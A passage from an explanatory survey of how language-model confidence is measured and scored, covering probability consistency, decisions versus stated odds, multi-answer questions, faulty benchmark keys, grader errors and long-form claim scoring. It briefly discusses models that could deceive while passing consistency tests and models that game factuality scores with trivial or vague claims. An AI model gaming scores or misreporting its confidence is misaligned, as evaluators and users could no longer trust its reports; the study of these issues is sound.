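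| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, written probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance of the pair's total from one | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

With token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of the pairs. With written probabilities, it erred in the opposite direction. But Li and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which GPT-5's probabilities for two complementary events added up to almost exactly one. Passing the negation check doesn't guarantee consistency, though. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation had sums fairly close to one, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

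That total also reveals a calibration error without an answer key. Since exactly one of the three labels is right, a third of the statements of the form "the label is X" must be true. Jev gave them an average probability of 0.38, which is nearly five percentage points too high. This check detects only errors in the average. A system that always gives each label a third and each negation two thirds passes all the checks that Li and colleagues used, although its answers don't depend on the item.

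### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A doctor who puts the risk of heart disease at 5% but treats the patient for it may have understated the risk or may consider a missed case very bad. One decision isn't enough to tell which. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found a way to compare stated probabilities with decisions without assuming anything about how bad the decision-maker considers a mistake (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026).

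In one experiment, models received the details of a case and estimated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they received the same details and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, knowing the decision as well should not help predict whether the patient has the condition. But if, among patients given a 30% probability, those the model diagnosed have the condition more often than those it didn't, its decisions reflect information that its percentages leave out. Decisions should also shift toward diagnosis as the stated probability rises.

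The study covered heart disease, diabetes and, in children, fever and crying, with 200 cases each. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the test of whether decisions add information. The table shows how much knowing the decision reduced the squared error in predicting who was ill:

| Model | Average over four conditions | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 10% |
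| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 15% |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but less so for heart disease. Some of the effect may be noise. A stated percentage varies from one sample to the next, so a decision made in another conversation gives a second noisy estimate for the same case, and two noisy estimates predict better than one. In the test of direction, decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly moved against it only for Llama on fever.

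The Brier score of a stated probability is still valid when the model doesn't act in line with that probability, because the score depends only on the probability and the outcome. But it may be a poor guide to what the model does when it makes the decision itself. Acting in line with stated probabilities is also different from stating coherent ones, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily state probabilities that were consistent with each other.

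### Degrees of belief

A model that passed both decision tests might still not believe its own percentages. Yamin and colleagues say that passing would only make the model indistinguishable, on those cases, from a decision maker who believes the percentages they give, and that a model capable of deliberate deception could also pass.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether language models have such beliefs at all. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a "credence", usually understood as a mental state that, together with a person's desires, explains their actions. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean this literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual measures (stated confidence,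 answer frequency and token probability) may not track them, in which case most published claims about what models are confident of would be false. For example, when Qwen's token probability and written probability for the same claim differ, at most one can be its credence.

A weather model has no beliefs either, but its "70% chance of rain" can still be given a Brier score the next day, because the score, (q − y)², depends only on the forecast probability q and the outcome y. Keeling and Street agree that if the aim is only to get calibrated probabilities, it doesn't matter whether credences lie behind them. But many researchers, they argue, also want to make models honest about their own uncertainty. They cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who observed in 2022 that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

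If Keeling and Street are right, a model's Brier score isn't evidence of whether it reports its own confidence truthfully or lies about it. The score itself doesn't change, and a hospital can still find out how often a model's "90%" diagnoses are correct without knowing whether the model believes them. The comparison with weather models doesn't show that language models lack beliefs. A weather model can be wrong but not dishonest. If language models have credences, however, their percentages could misreport them, and comparing those percentages with outcomes wouldn't reveal it.

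The two arguments against giving 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its negation also differ in how much they depend on belief. The sure loss shows that someone is irrational only if they believe those probabilities and are willing to bet on them. A model without beliefs or money isn't irrational, although the shopkeeper who relies on its figures still loses 15 cents. The Brier argument doesn't require belief, because the score is calculated from only the two numbers and the outcome.

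## Questions with several correct answers or a faulty key

Even a one-word answer can be hard to mark, because a question may have more correct answers than its author thought of, or the answer key may be wrong.

"Name one of the solar system's giant planets" has four correct answers: Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. A model that knows all four and gives each in a quarter of its replies is always right. But if a researcher uses answer frequency as the forecast, each answer gets a probability of 0.25 and a Brier score of (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. A model that knows only Jupiter and always gives that answer gets a perfect score of zero. Even a model that guesses blindly among four options on a question with one correct answer does better, averaging 0.1875.

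The 0.25 is a good forecast of whether the next reply will be "Saturn", but not of whether "Saturn" is correct. Answer frequencies add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities of being right only if there is a single right answer. Grouping replies by meaning doesn't help, since Saturn and Neptune are different answers.

### How extra correct answers lower confidence

Wang, Ni and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). They built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions in six domains, including awards, political offices and rivers. Equal numbers of questions have one, two, four and six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, so widening the range of years adds correct answers but requires the same kind of knowledge.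 Ten experts checked the underlying facts and filled in missing names, because a right answer missing from the key would be marked wrong.

They tried 15 ways of measuring confidence on nine models. These are some of the averages for Llama 3.1 70B:

| | One correct answer | Two | Four | Six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 48% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement among samples | 51% | 49% | 40% | 36% |
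| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| Token probability of "true" when asked to check its answer | 79% | 79% | 77% | 75% |

When questions had one correct answer, agreement among samples was within about three points of accuracy, but when they had six, it was 26 points below accuracy. Stated confidence was much too high regardless of the number of correct answers. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed as that number increased, mainly because accuracy rose.

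The drop in agreement was 15 points for this model but only 6 for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the correct answers and so vary their replies more. As evidence, they report that larger models gave more different answers with a probability above 10%. If this is right, a model that knows more of the correct answers will look less confident when its confidence is measured by sampling.

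The problem is worst when a test mixes questions with different numbers of correct answers. On questions with one correct answer, a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% of the time. This fell to 75% on a mixture of all four kinds of question.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers. If a model has learned the names of the giant planets, it puts nearly all its probability on those four names when asked for one, so a batch of samples covers most of it. If it hasn't learned the name of an obscure prizewinner, it spreads its probability over many names, and the same number of samples covers little. Adding up answer frequencies wouldn't work, because they always total one.

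On the mixture, the new measure ranked right answers above wrong ones 77% of the time, a gain of less than two points. The measure isn't a probability of being right. If a model divides all its probability between tungsten, tantalum and rhenium, the sum is 1, although only tungsten has atomic number 74. The main results cover only ranking, so they don't show whether the sums would get a good Brier score.

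### A separate probability for each answer

A cleaner repair is to change the event. Instead of dividing 100% among the answers, the model forecasts "this answer is acceptable" for each one:

| Answer | Probability that it is acceptable | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jupiter | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Saturn | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Neptune | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Pluto | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

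These probabilities add up to 2.97, which is coherent because more than one answer can be acceptable. The total is the expected number of acceptable answers on the list. Over many questions, the average total should match the average number of answers that turn out to be acceptable.

One way to get such a probability is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is true. The last row of the earlier table comes from this method and shows a drop of only 4 points as the number of correct answers rose from one to six. The question refers to the right event, but the model isn't very good at answering it. The method was worse than agreement at ranking right answers above wrong ones, scoring 73% on single-answer questions and 67% on the mixture.

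The probabilities a model gives to each answer don't determine the chance that at least one is right. Suppose it gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If exactly one of any two can't be right alongside the other, so that only one diagnosis can be right, the chance is 1. If the three are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.71. If the second and third can be right only when the first is, the chance is 0.4. A researcher who wants to score "at least one is right" has to ask the model for that probability too.

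The method still requires a key that lists every acceptable answer. Nobody could write one for "name a great scientist", so a question like that has to be narrowed before it can be scored.

### Training a model to list several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the RLCR reward, which pays for correctness and subtracts the squared error, to lists of answers. The model reasons once, then gives K different answers, each with its own confidence. Its reward is

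reward = Σ y_i − (1/K) × Σ (q_i − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 if answer i is on the list of correct answers. With three answers and honest confidence, an answer with a chance p of being right contributes (2p + p²)/3 on average. This rises with p, so the model gains nothing by filling the list with answers it knows are wrong. It also rewards progress on hard questions better than RLCR does. Raising an answer's chance from 5% to 15% adds 0.07, compared with 0.02 under the single-answer reward.

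The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question, and used three kinds of question. The medical cases come from DDXPlus, where the key lists several plausible conditions for each patient. The HotpotQA questions have one correct answer, but the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it. The programming tasks come from MBPP. Each has many correct solutions, and software tests check the model's answers. The table covers the first of the three answers, and its last column follows from the accuracy.

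| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical cases | 43% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 19% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Programming | 48% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The model was very well calibrated on the medical cases, but its confidences did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the other two sets, it would have scored better if it had given its overall accuracy as the confidence for every first answer. Rewarding calibration still helped, since a version trained only to list correct answers had worse Brier scores on all three sets.

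On HotpotQA, ordinary RLCR with one answer had a calibration error of only 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the multi-answer model tended to make its three confidences add up to one, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. Training allowed lower totals, but the model didn't learn to produce them. This may have done little harm on the medical cases, where an average of 0.77 of the three diagnoses were correct, so a total near one wasn't far off. The one medical reply they print gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30, which add up to one.

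A reader could easily mistake that 0.40 for the probability that the patient has tuberculosis. The DDXPlus key lists conditions that are plausible given the symptoms, so 0.40 is the probability that tuberculosis belongs on that list. A good score on such forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy about which disease the patient has.

### Forecasting the key instead of the truth

Now suppose that every question has one correct answer, but 5% of the keys are wrong, at random. A model that knows every answer and states 100% confidence gets a Brier score of 0 on 95% of the questions and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.05. If it states 95% instead, its average is

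0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

So even a model that is certain of the truth improves its score by reporting doubt about the key.

Wrong keys lower the measured accuracy of strong models most. If 5% of the keys are wrong and never match the model's answer, a model that is right 2% of the time loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, while one that is right 98% of the time loses almost five points. Errors in the key can therefore go unnoticed while a test is too hard for every model.

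Selecting difficult questions raises the share that have faulty keys. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and a model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly, a researcher who keeps only the questions the model appears to get wrong will keep 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 3% to 13%. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam both used this type of filter, though people also checked the answers in each.

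If the error rate is known and is the same for all answers, a researcher can correct for it. For a stated probability q and an outcome y of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), the Brier score equals q² + (1 − 2q)y. With 5% of keys wrong, using 1/0.95 instead of 1 for y in this formula whenever an answer is marked right gives the correct average score. A model that is always certain and right then scores −0.053 on 95% of questions and 1 on the other 5%, which averages zero. In practice, even test writers have misjudged the error rate.

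### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it came out, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original error estimate as 7% and the rate of known uncorrected errors as 2%. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid.

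The corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, addresses errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Some of the errors may have been in a problem's wording or in the script that checks submissions, so the share of wrong answers in the key may be lower than 42%. But if correct answers to a third of the problems were marked wrong, a perfect mathematician who stated 99% confidence each time would have looked overconfident by about 32 percentage points.

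The errors also change what the older results mean. In the October 2025 article, Epoch estimated that the available models would solve less than 70% of the problems in the three lower tiers, no matter how many times they were run. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard. Fatal errors in a third of the problems could by themselves explain nearly all of the unsolved 30%.

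Faulty tests are just as common in programming. SWE-bench Pro gives models a description of a software change and runs hidden tests on the code they write. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for an older set, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a human-supervised automated review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27%), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

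Some of these tests reject working code because it doesn't follow details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a class. Others check too little and accept incomplete changes. The best models now pass 80% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks are broken ones that these models pass. The tests may be weak, or the models may have guessed or remembered what the original programmers wrote. A confidence that predicts these passes well is therefore partly a forecast of the tests' peculiarities.

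### Matching an answer to the key

Even with a correct key, someone has to decide whether a differently worded answer matches it. The simplest method, exact match, accepts only the same string of characters. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared this method with human judgments of 141 short answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged correct and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong.

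Most researchers now use a language model as the grader. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, a model grader agreed with human raters on 88% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that the raters had accepted, often because it wasn't specific enough. Feng and colleagues also tested several graders on 384 longer answers from chatbots and older systems. For graders that give partial credit, the table shows the average error.

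| Grader | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match, short answers | 42% | 0% |
| Exact match, longer answers | 82% | 1% |
| Model grader, legal questions | 15% | 3% |
| Model grader with a right-or-wrong verdict, longer answers | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm, longer answers | 8% | 7% |

Feng and colleagues designed a grader, FactForm, that accepts any answer matching the key. It compares other answers with facts it has looked up using only the question. This lets it accept many correct answers that the key omits, but it also accepts a few more wrong ones.

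If a grader marks right answers as right with probability a, and wrong answers as right with probability b, the best forecast for an answer with probability p of being right is p × a + (1 − p) × b. The legal grader marks right answers as right 85% of the time, so a model that is certain of its answer should state 85%.

Some graders do much better. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with a human on 98% of single-answer questions and 99% of multi-answer ones, for which its instructions included every correct answer. Model graders can also be too lenient. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, used two graders with similar error rates, 5.0% and 6.2%, but one tended to mark answers down and the other tended to mark them up. The same model would look more overconfident under the stricter grader.

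The average error rate doesn't show whether a grader will distort a comparison. Suppose two methods give a correct answer confidences of 0.72 and 1.00. The second has the better Brier score, 0 against 0.08. If exact match rejects the answer because of its wording, the scores become 1 and 0.52, and the first method wins. Feng and colleagues give the general formula:

change in the Brier gap = −2 × average of (q_A − q_B) × (s − y)

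where q_A and q_B are the two confidences, s is the grader's mark and y is the truth. An error has no effect if the two methods state the same confidence. If a grader mostly rejects correct answers, it favours whichever method is less confident about them.

This happened in their pilot study, where they used exact match to choose adjustments to two models' stated confidence. On the 141 answers, the adjusted confidences scored 0.239 better than the original ones when graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse when graded by human judgment. With the adjusted confidences, a user who accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have lost 57 more correct answers per 100 and avoided only 8 more wrong ones. In a second experiment with new questions, the adjusted confidences were worse by 0.017, which could be due to chance.

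Grading errors can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) used Omni-Judge, a small model trained for grading, and GPT-5 mini to mark five models' answers to 4,181 competition mathematics problems. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the accuracy Omni-Judge assigned to each model ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's figure to 4 points above it. Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini did the marking. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements over GPT-5's answers. After excluding 14 cases with a faulty problem or key, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96% of the rest, mostly because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal.

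### When the grader overrides the key

A model grader may also have learned answers in training that conflict with the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and told graders to mark answers by the key given. When the wrong keys for science questions were chosen at random, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that plainly matched the new key. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

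When the answer key is wrong, a grader like GPT-4o may accidentally mark a true answer as right even though it doesn't match the key. This happens only sometimes, so the score doesn't consistently track either whether the answer matches the key or whether it is true. The grader may also make the same errors as the model it is marking, especially if both come from the same developer, and then the outcome used to score the forecast isn't independent of the model that made it.

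A grader that follows a faulty key repeats its mistakes. Ballon and colleagues examined a problem that requires finding all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, the largest being 3 and 1, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general formula that covers every pair, and the grader, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct.

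## Biographies and other long answers

A one-paragraph biography may make dozens of claims, unlike the short answer to "Name one of the giant planets." In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a small model trained for factual accuracy the request "Write a paragraph bio about Rory Byrne." Byrne is a South African engineer who designed Formula One cars for Toleman, Benetton and Ferrari. The model got his sport and his work for Ferrari right, but it wrongly said that he was British and had worked for Williams.

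A single probability that the whole text is correct gives a reader little information. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A reader can expect 28 or 29 of the claims to be true, but could take "21%" to mean that most of the text is wrong, and can't tell from it which claims to check. A single outcome for the whole text is also crude, because a biography with one wrong date is scored the same as one that is entirely invented.

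Researchers have therefore tried scoring a probability for each claim. They have also tried letting someone read the text, asking that reader questions, and scoring the reader's forecasts.

### A probability for each claim

To score claims, a researcher splits the text into statements that someone can check one at a time, gets a probability for each, and looks up whether it is true. Suppose a model makes five claims about Byrne:

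| Claim | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He designed Formula One cars | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| He worked for Ferrari | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| He worked for Benetton | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| He worked for Toleman | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| He is British | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |

The average Brier score is 0.14, and the mistake about his nationality accounts for 70% of the total.

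If the five claims were independent, the chance that all are true would be the product of their probabilities, 0.29. But the claims are connected, so learning whether one is true can change the probability of others. Benetton took over the Toleman team and Byrne stayed on, so a model that is right about Toleman is probably right about Benetton too. A designer at Ferrari's racing team almost certainly designed Formula One cars. If the Toleman claim can be true only when the Benetton claim is, the probability that both are true is 0.60, not 0.48. If the Ferrari claim can be true only when the Formula One claim is, the probability that both are true is 0.90. With no other connections, the chance that all five are true is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.38.

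Depending on how the claims are connected, the chance that all five are correct can be anywhere from zero to 0.60. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely claim. The chance can be as low as zero because the five chances of error add up to 1.05, which is enough for every possible case to contain at least one error. If a user needs to know how likely the whole biography is to be correct, the model has to output that probability separately.

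The Brier score can be averaged over claims that aren't independent. Expected scores add up even when claims are related, so reporting an honest probability for each claim still gives the best expected average. But related claims provide less evidence about the model than the same number of independent ones. If the model has confused Byrne with another engineer, all five claims may be wrong. A standard approximation is that n claims, in texts of m claims each, provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent claims, where r is the correlation between claims in the same text. With 100 biographies of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 claims provide about as much evidence as 420 independent ones.

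Research reports have a more definite structure, in which a conclusion rests on supporting claims. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) proposes multiplying the score for a conclusion by the share of its supporting claims that are right. A correct conclusion with three of its four supporting claims right earns 0.75, and a wrong conclusion earns zero whatever its support. The paper's reason is that users are unlikely to trust even a correct conclusion if some of the support is wrong. This score measures accuracy and can be a fraction rather than a yes-or-no outcome, so a forecaster would still have to give separate probabilities for the conclusion and each supporting claim.

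### How to split a text and what to count

The same text can get quite different scores depending on how finely the researcher splits it into claims. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969". This sentence also implies that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. If a model wrote 1968 instead of 1969, a researcher who kept the sentence whole would count zero correct claims out of one, while a researcher who listed all four statements would count three out of four.

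Splitting a claim also requires deciding which probability to give each part. One of the models that Band and colleagues trained assigned 75% confidence to the claim that Byrne had been chief designer "for Formula 1 teams like Ferrari and McLaren". He worked for Ferrari but not McLaren, so the claim as a whole is false and has a Brier score of 0.56. If each half is also assigned 75%, their scores average 0.31. But 75% is only a lower limit for each half, because each must be at least as likely as both together, and the model's output didn't include separate probabilities.

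The researcher must then decide which claims count. Band and colleagues drop subjective ones, which presumably include "renowned". Claims for which nobody can find evidence either way are harder to handle. If a biography has 14 confirmed claims, 2 refuted ones and 4 with no evidence, its accuracy is 88% if the last four are excluded and 70% if they count as false. Counting them as false will make a model that knows obscure facts look overconfident.

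Omissions don't affect either figure. A biography of Byrne that never mentions Ferrari can have perfect accuracy, although it leaves out the best-known part of his career. Researchers detect omissions by measuring recall, the share of facts on a reference list that the text includes. *Characterizing Deep Research* allows important facts to be given more weight. An omission shouldn't be scored as a forecast of 0%, because leaving out Ferrari isn't the same as denying that he worked there. Recall therefore has to be reported separately, alongside the Brier score.

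### Safe and trivial claims

A model that writes a biography also determines which claims the researcher will score, so it can raise its average score by making easy ones. Jiang and colleagues asked a version of ChatGPT to repeat something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami in different words. It wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league. They report that models trained to write like this can easily have more than 80% of their claims confirmed without providing any substantial knowledge.

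A model can also improve its Brier score by adding obvious claims. If it adds five claims like "Byrne is a person" to the earlier list, each at 99%, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and its average Brier score falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Summing the scores instead of averaging them removes this advantage, but then the best possible total is zero, which the model can get by writing nothing.

Jiang and colleagues filter the claims before checking them. They start with a list of facts that are true of nearly any subject, such as "is a person" or "breathes", and weight each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those facts:

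weight = −ln P(claim, given the obvious facts)

A claim with a 99% probability on that basis has a weight of 0.01, and one with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. A program then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. This removes repetitions and also penalizes a writer who lists every alternative. If an answer says both "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails", half its claims are true. The program instead keeps the combined claim that the coin lands both ways, which is false, so the accuracy drops to zero.

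A filter for surprising claims isn't enough to protect a Brier score, though. "Byrne won the Nobel Prize in Physics, 0%" is a surprising claim, and it gets a perfect Brier score because the claim is false. As with short answers, a reward for calibration has to include credit for being right.

### Scoring what a reader learns

Band and colleagues avoid the problem of trivial claims by having someone else choose the questions. A reader sees the text, receives a question on the same topic and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The researchers call the model linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

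For example, they asked for a paragraph on a classic novel whose young hero hides inside an apple barrel on a ship. Their trained model gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. A reader who relies on this paragraph will put 75% on *Treasure Island*, the correct answer, and get a log score of ln(0.75) = −0.29. Adding an obvious fact, such as that the book has pages, wouldn't change the reader's forecast or the score.

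Calibration of this kind also helps a reader decide when to act on an answer. Suppose the reader can act on the most likely answer or decline, and declining is 0.3 times as bad as making a mistake. Band and colleagues show that if the forecasts are calibrated, acting whenever confidence is above 70% does at least as well on average as using any other cutoff.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, they took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and had another model, Claude 2, turn each into a request for a paragraph. Llama, before this training, wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude then merged the eight into one, adding statements of confidence that reflected how many of them contained each claim. Llama learned to imitate the merged paragraphs, so at this stage its statements of confidence roughly described how often a claim appeared across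 its answers.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader forecast the answer to the original trivia question, and the reward was the log score of that forecast. Calling Claude for every forecast would have cost too much, so the researchers trained two smaller networks to imitate it. One lists the candidate answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each candidate a probability.

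Because the second network judges each candidate separately, it could give 100% to several at once and get a perfect log score whichever was right. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty:

reward = ln(probability of the correct answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

They prove that the rule is strictly proper with any multiplier above 1.

### Results with simulated and human readers

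For comparison, Band and colleagues trained the same base model with rewards for factual accuracy only. In the next table, the first five rows show the calibration error of the reader's forecasts, and the last row shows the calibration error of individual claims.

| Test | Accuracy, factuality training | Accuracy, linguistic calibration | Calibration error, factuality training | Calibration error, first stage only | Calibration error, both stages |
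| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 65% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 60% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Jeopardy questions | 64% | 66% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56% | 57% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 38% | 39% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Biographies of 500 people | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The factuality-trained model stated no confidence, so the researchers counted every answer as 100% confident when they used a simulated reader. This makes its calibration error equal to its error rate, and nearly any expression of doubt would improve on it. The last two columns are a better test of the reader-based reward, which lowered the calibration error in every row. The model trained with this reward also used a wide range of confidence levels, so it didn't get these results by giving its average accuracy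 as its confidence every time.

For the biographies, the researchers again checked claims one at a time. Claude split each text into claims, removed the subjective ones and compared the rest with Wikipedia. Accuracy was seven points higher than with factuality training, although neither model had been trained to write biographies. Band and colleagues found a similar improvement after the first stage alone and attribute it to a larger share of vague claims, which are easier to get right. The biography test therefore rewards safe claims, which did not have to count in the question-based tests.

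GPT-4 did better on the biographies when the researchers simply asked it to include probabilities, with an accuracy of 76% and a calibration error of 0.21. With the same instruction, its calibration error on TriviaQA was also 0.21, about twice that of the much smaller trained model.

### The choice of reader and questions

A linguistic calibration score depends on both the text and its reader. Suppose a model writes "likely" next to claims that turn out true 75% of the time. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.19. A reader who takes it to mean 90% is overconfident by 15 points and has an expected score of 0.21. In the biography test, Claude interpreted such words with the help of a list from a 1990 study of how people understand them. The list gives "likely" as 75% and "possible" as 30%.

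Readers also bring their own knowledge, so a doctor might give a good forecast after reading a bad clinical note. Band and colleagues told both the simulated and the human readers to ignore what they already knew, so that the forecasts would depend on the text.

The human results support the simulated ones less than they appear to in the table. The human readers saw the correct answer because they had to mark whether the text's leading answer matched it, and this could have influenced their forecasts. The researchers also stopped working with 5 of the 15 people they had selected, after those five began to disagree with Claude much more often. Even among the rest, the confidence that people and Claude read into the fully trained model's paragraphs had a correlation of only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between people on a small sample.

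The choice of questions matters as much. The fully trained model's biography of Byrne would help a reader who wanted to know what sport he worked in. But it named Ireland and Scotland as his possible birthplaces, so a reader who relied on it would give no probability to South Africa. In the trivia tests, each request for a paragraph came directly from the question the reader would have to answer, so the model could devote the paragraph to it. People who ask for a biography often don't yet know what they will need from it. If a paragraph contained no answer to the question, Band and colleagues counted it as a wrong answer with 100% confidence, which is a severe penalty for an omission.

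### Later training methods

More recent research has mostly returned to confidence in individual sentences or claims. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to put a confidence score on each sentence of a long answer. The method treats the sentence and its score as a single action, so the model can also improve its calibration by changing what it writes. It might replace a false claim with a true one, but it could also write vaguer sentences.

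In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims, with a confidence for each, before writing the final answer. They argue that rewarding the Brier score of a whole answer works badly because reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same request, and those answers make different claims. One biography may then score better than another because its claims were easier, even if its confidences were no better calibrated. They instead made pairs of answers with identical claims but different confidences, and trained the model to prefer the version whose confidences better fitted the facts.

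They then trained the model to make more true claims, without directly adjusting its confidences at this stage. Each claim earned 1 point if true, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6 whether or not it was true. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true, which discourages guessing. A trivial but true claim still earns 0.4, so a separate check has to reject irrelevant claims.

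After training, accuracy on biographies rose from 46% to 66%, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.239 to 0.268. Giving every claim the same confidence, equal to the trained model's overall accuracy, would have scored better, at 0.225. On another set, FactBench, the calibration error fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14.

A second method from 2026, in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues), changes only the wording of an answer. It retrieves hedging phrases, not documents. Three small language models stand in for human readers, and each rates every phrase three times for how confident it sounds. A dictionary stores each phrase's average rating and how much its ratings vary. To correct an answer, the researchers estimate its chance of being right, adjust that estimate using questions with known answers, and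 find the five phrases that come closest to it. Another model then rewrites the answer with those phrases as a guide.

They tested five open models on three sets of questions. When they based the estimate on agreement among 20 replies, the rewritten answers had 45% to 59% lower calibration error than the originals. The answers were short, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can keep track of many claims in a biography.

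Yeh and colleagues also propose a score that takes into account how much readers agree about a phrase, but it isn't proper. It follows from their definition that when readers agree closely, the expected score is about

½ × [ p × (1 − m)/m + (1 − p) × m/(1 − m) ]

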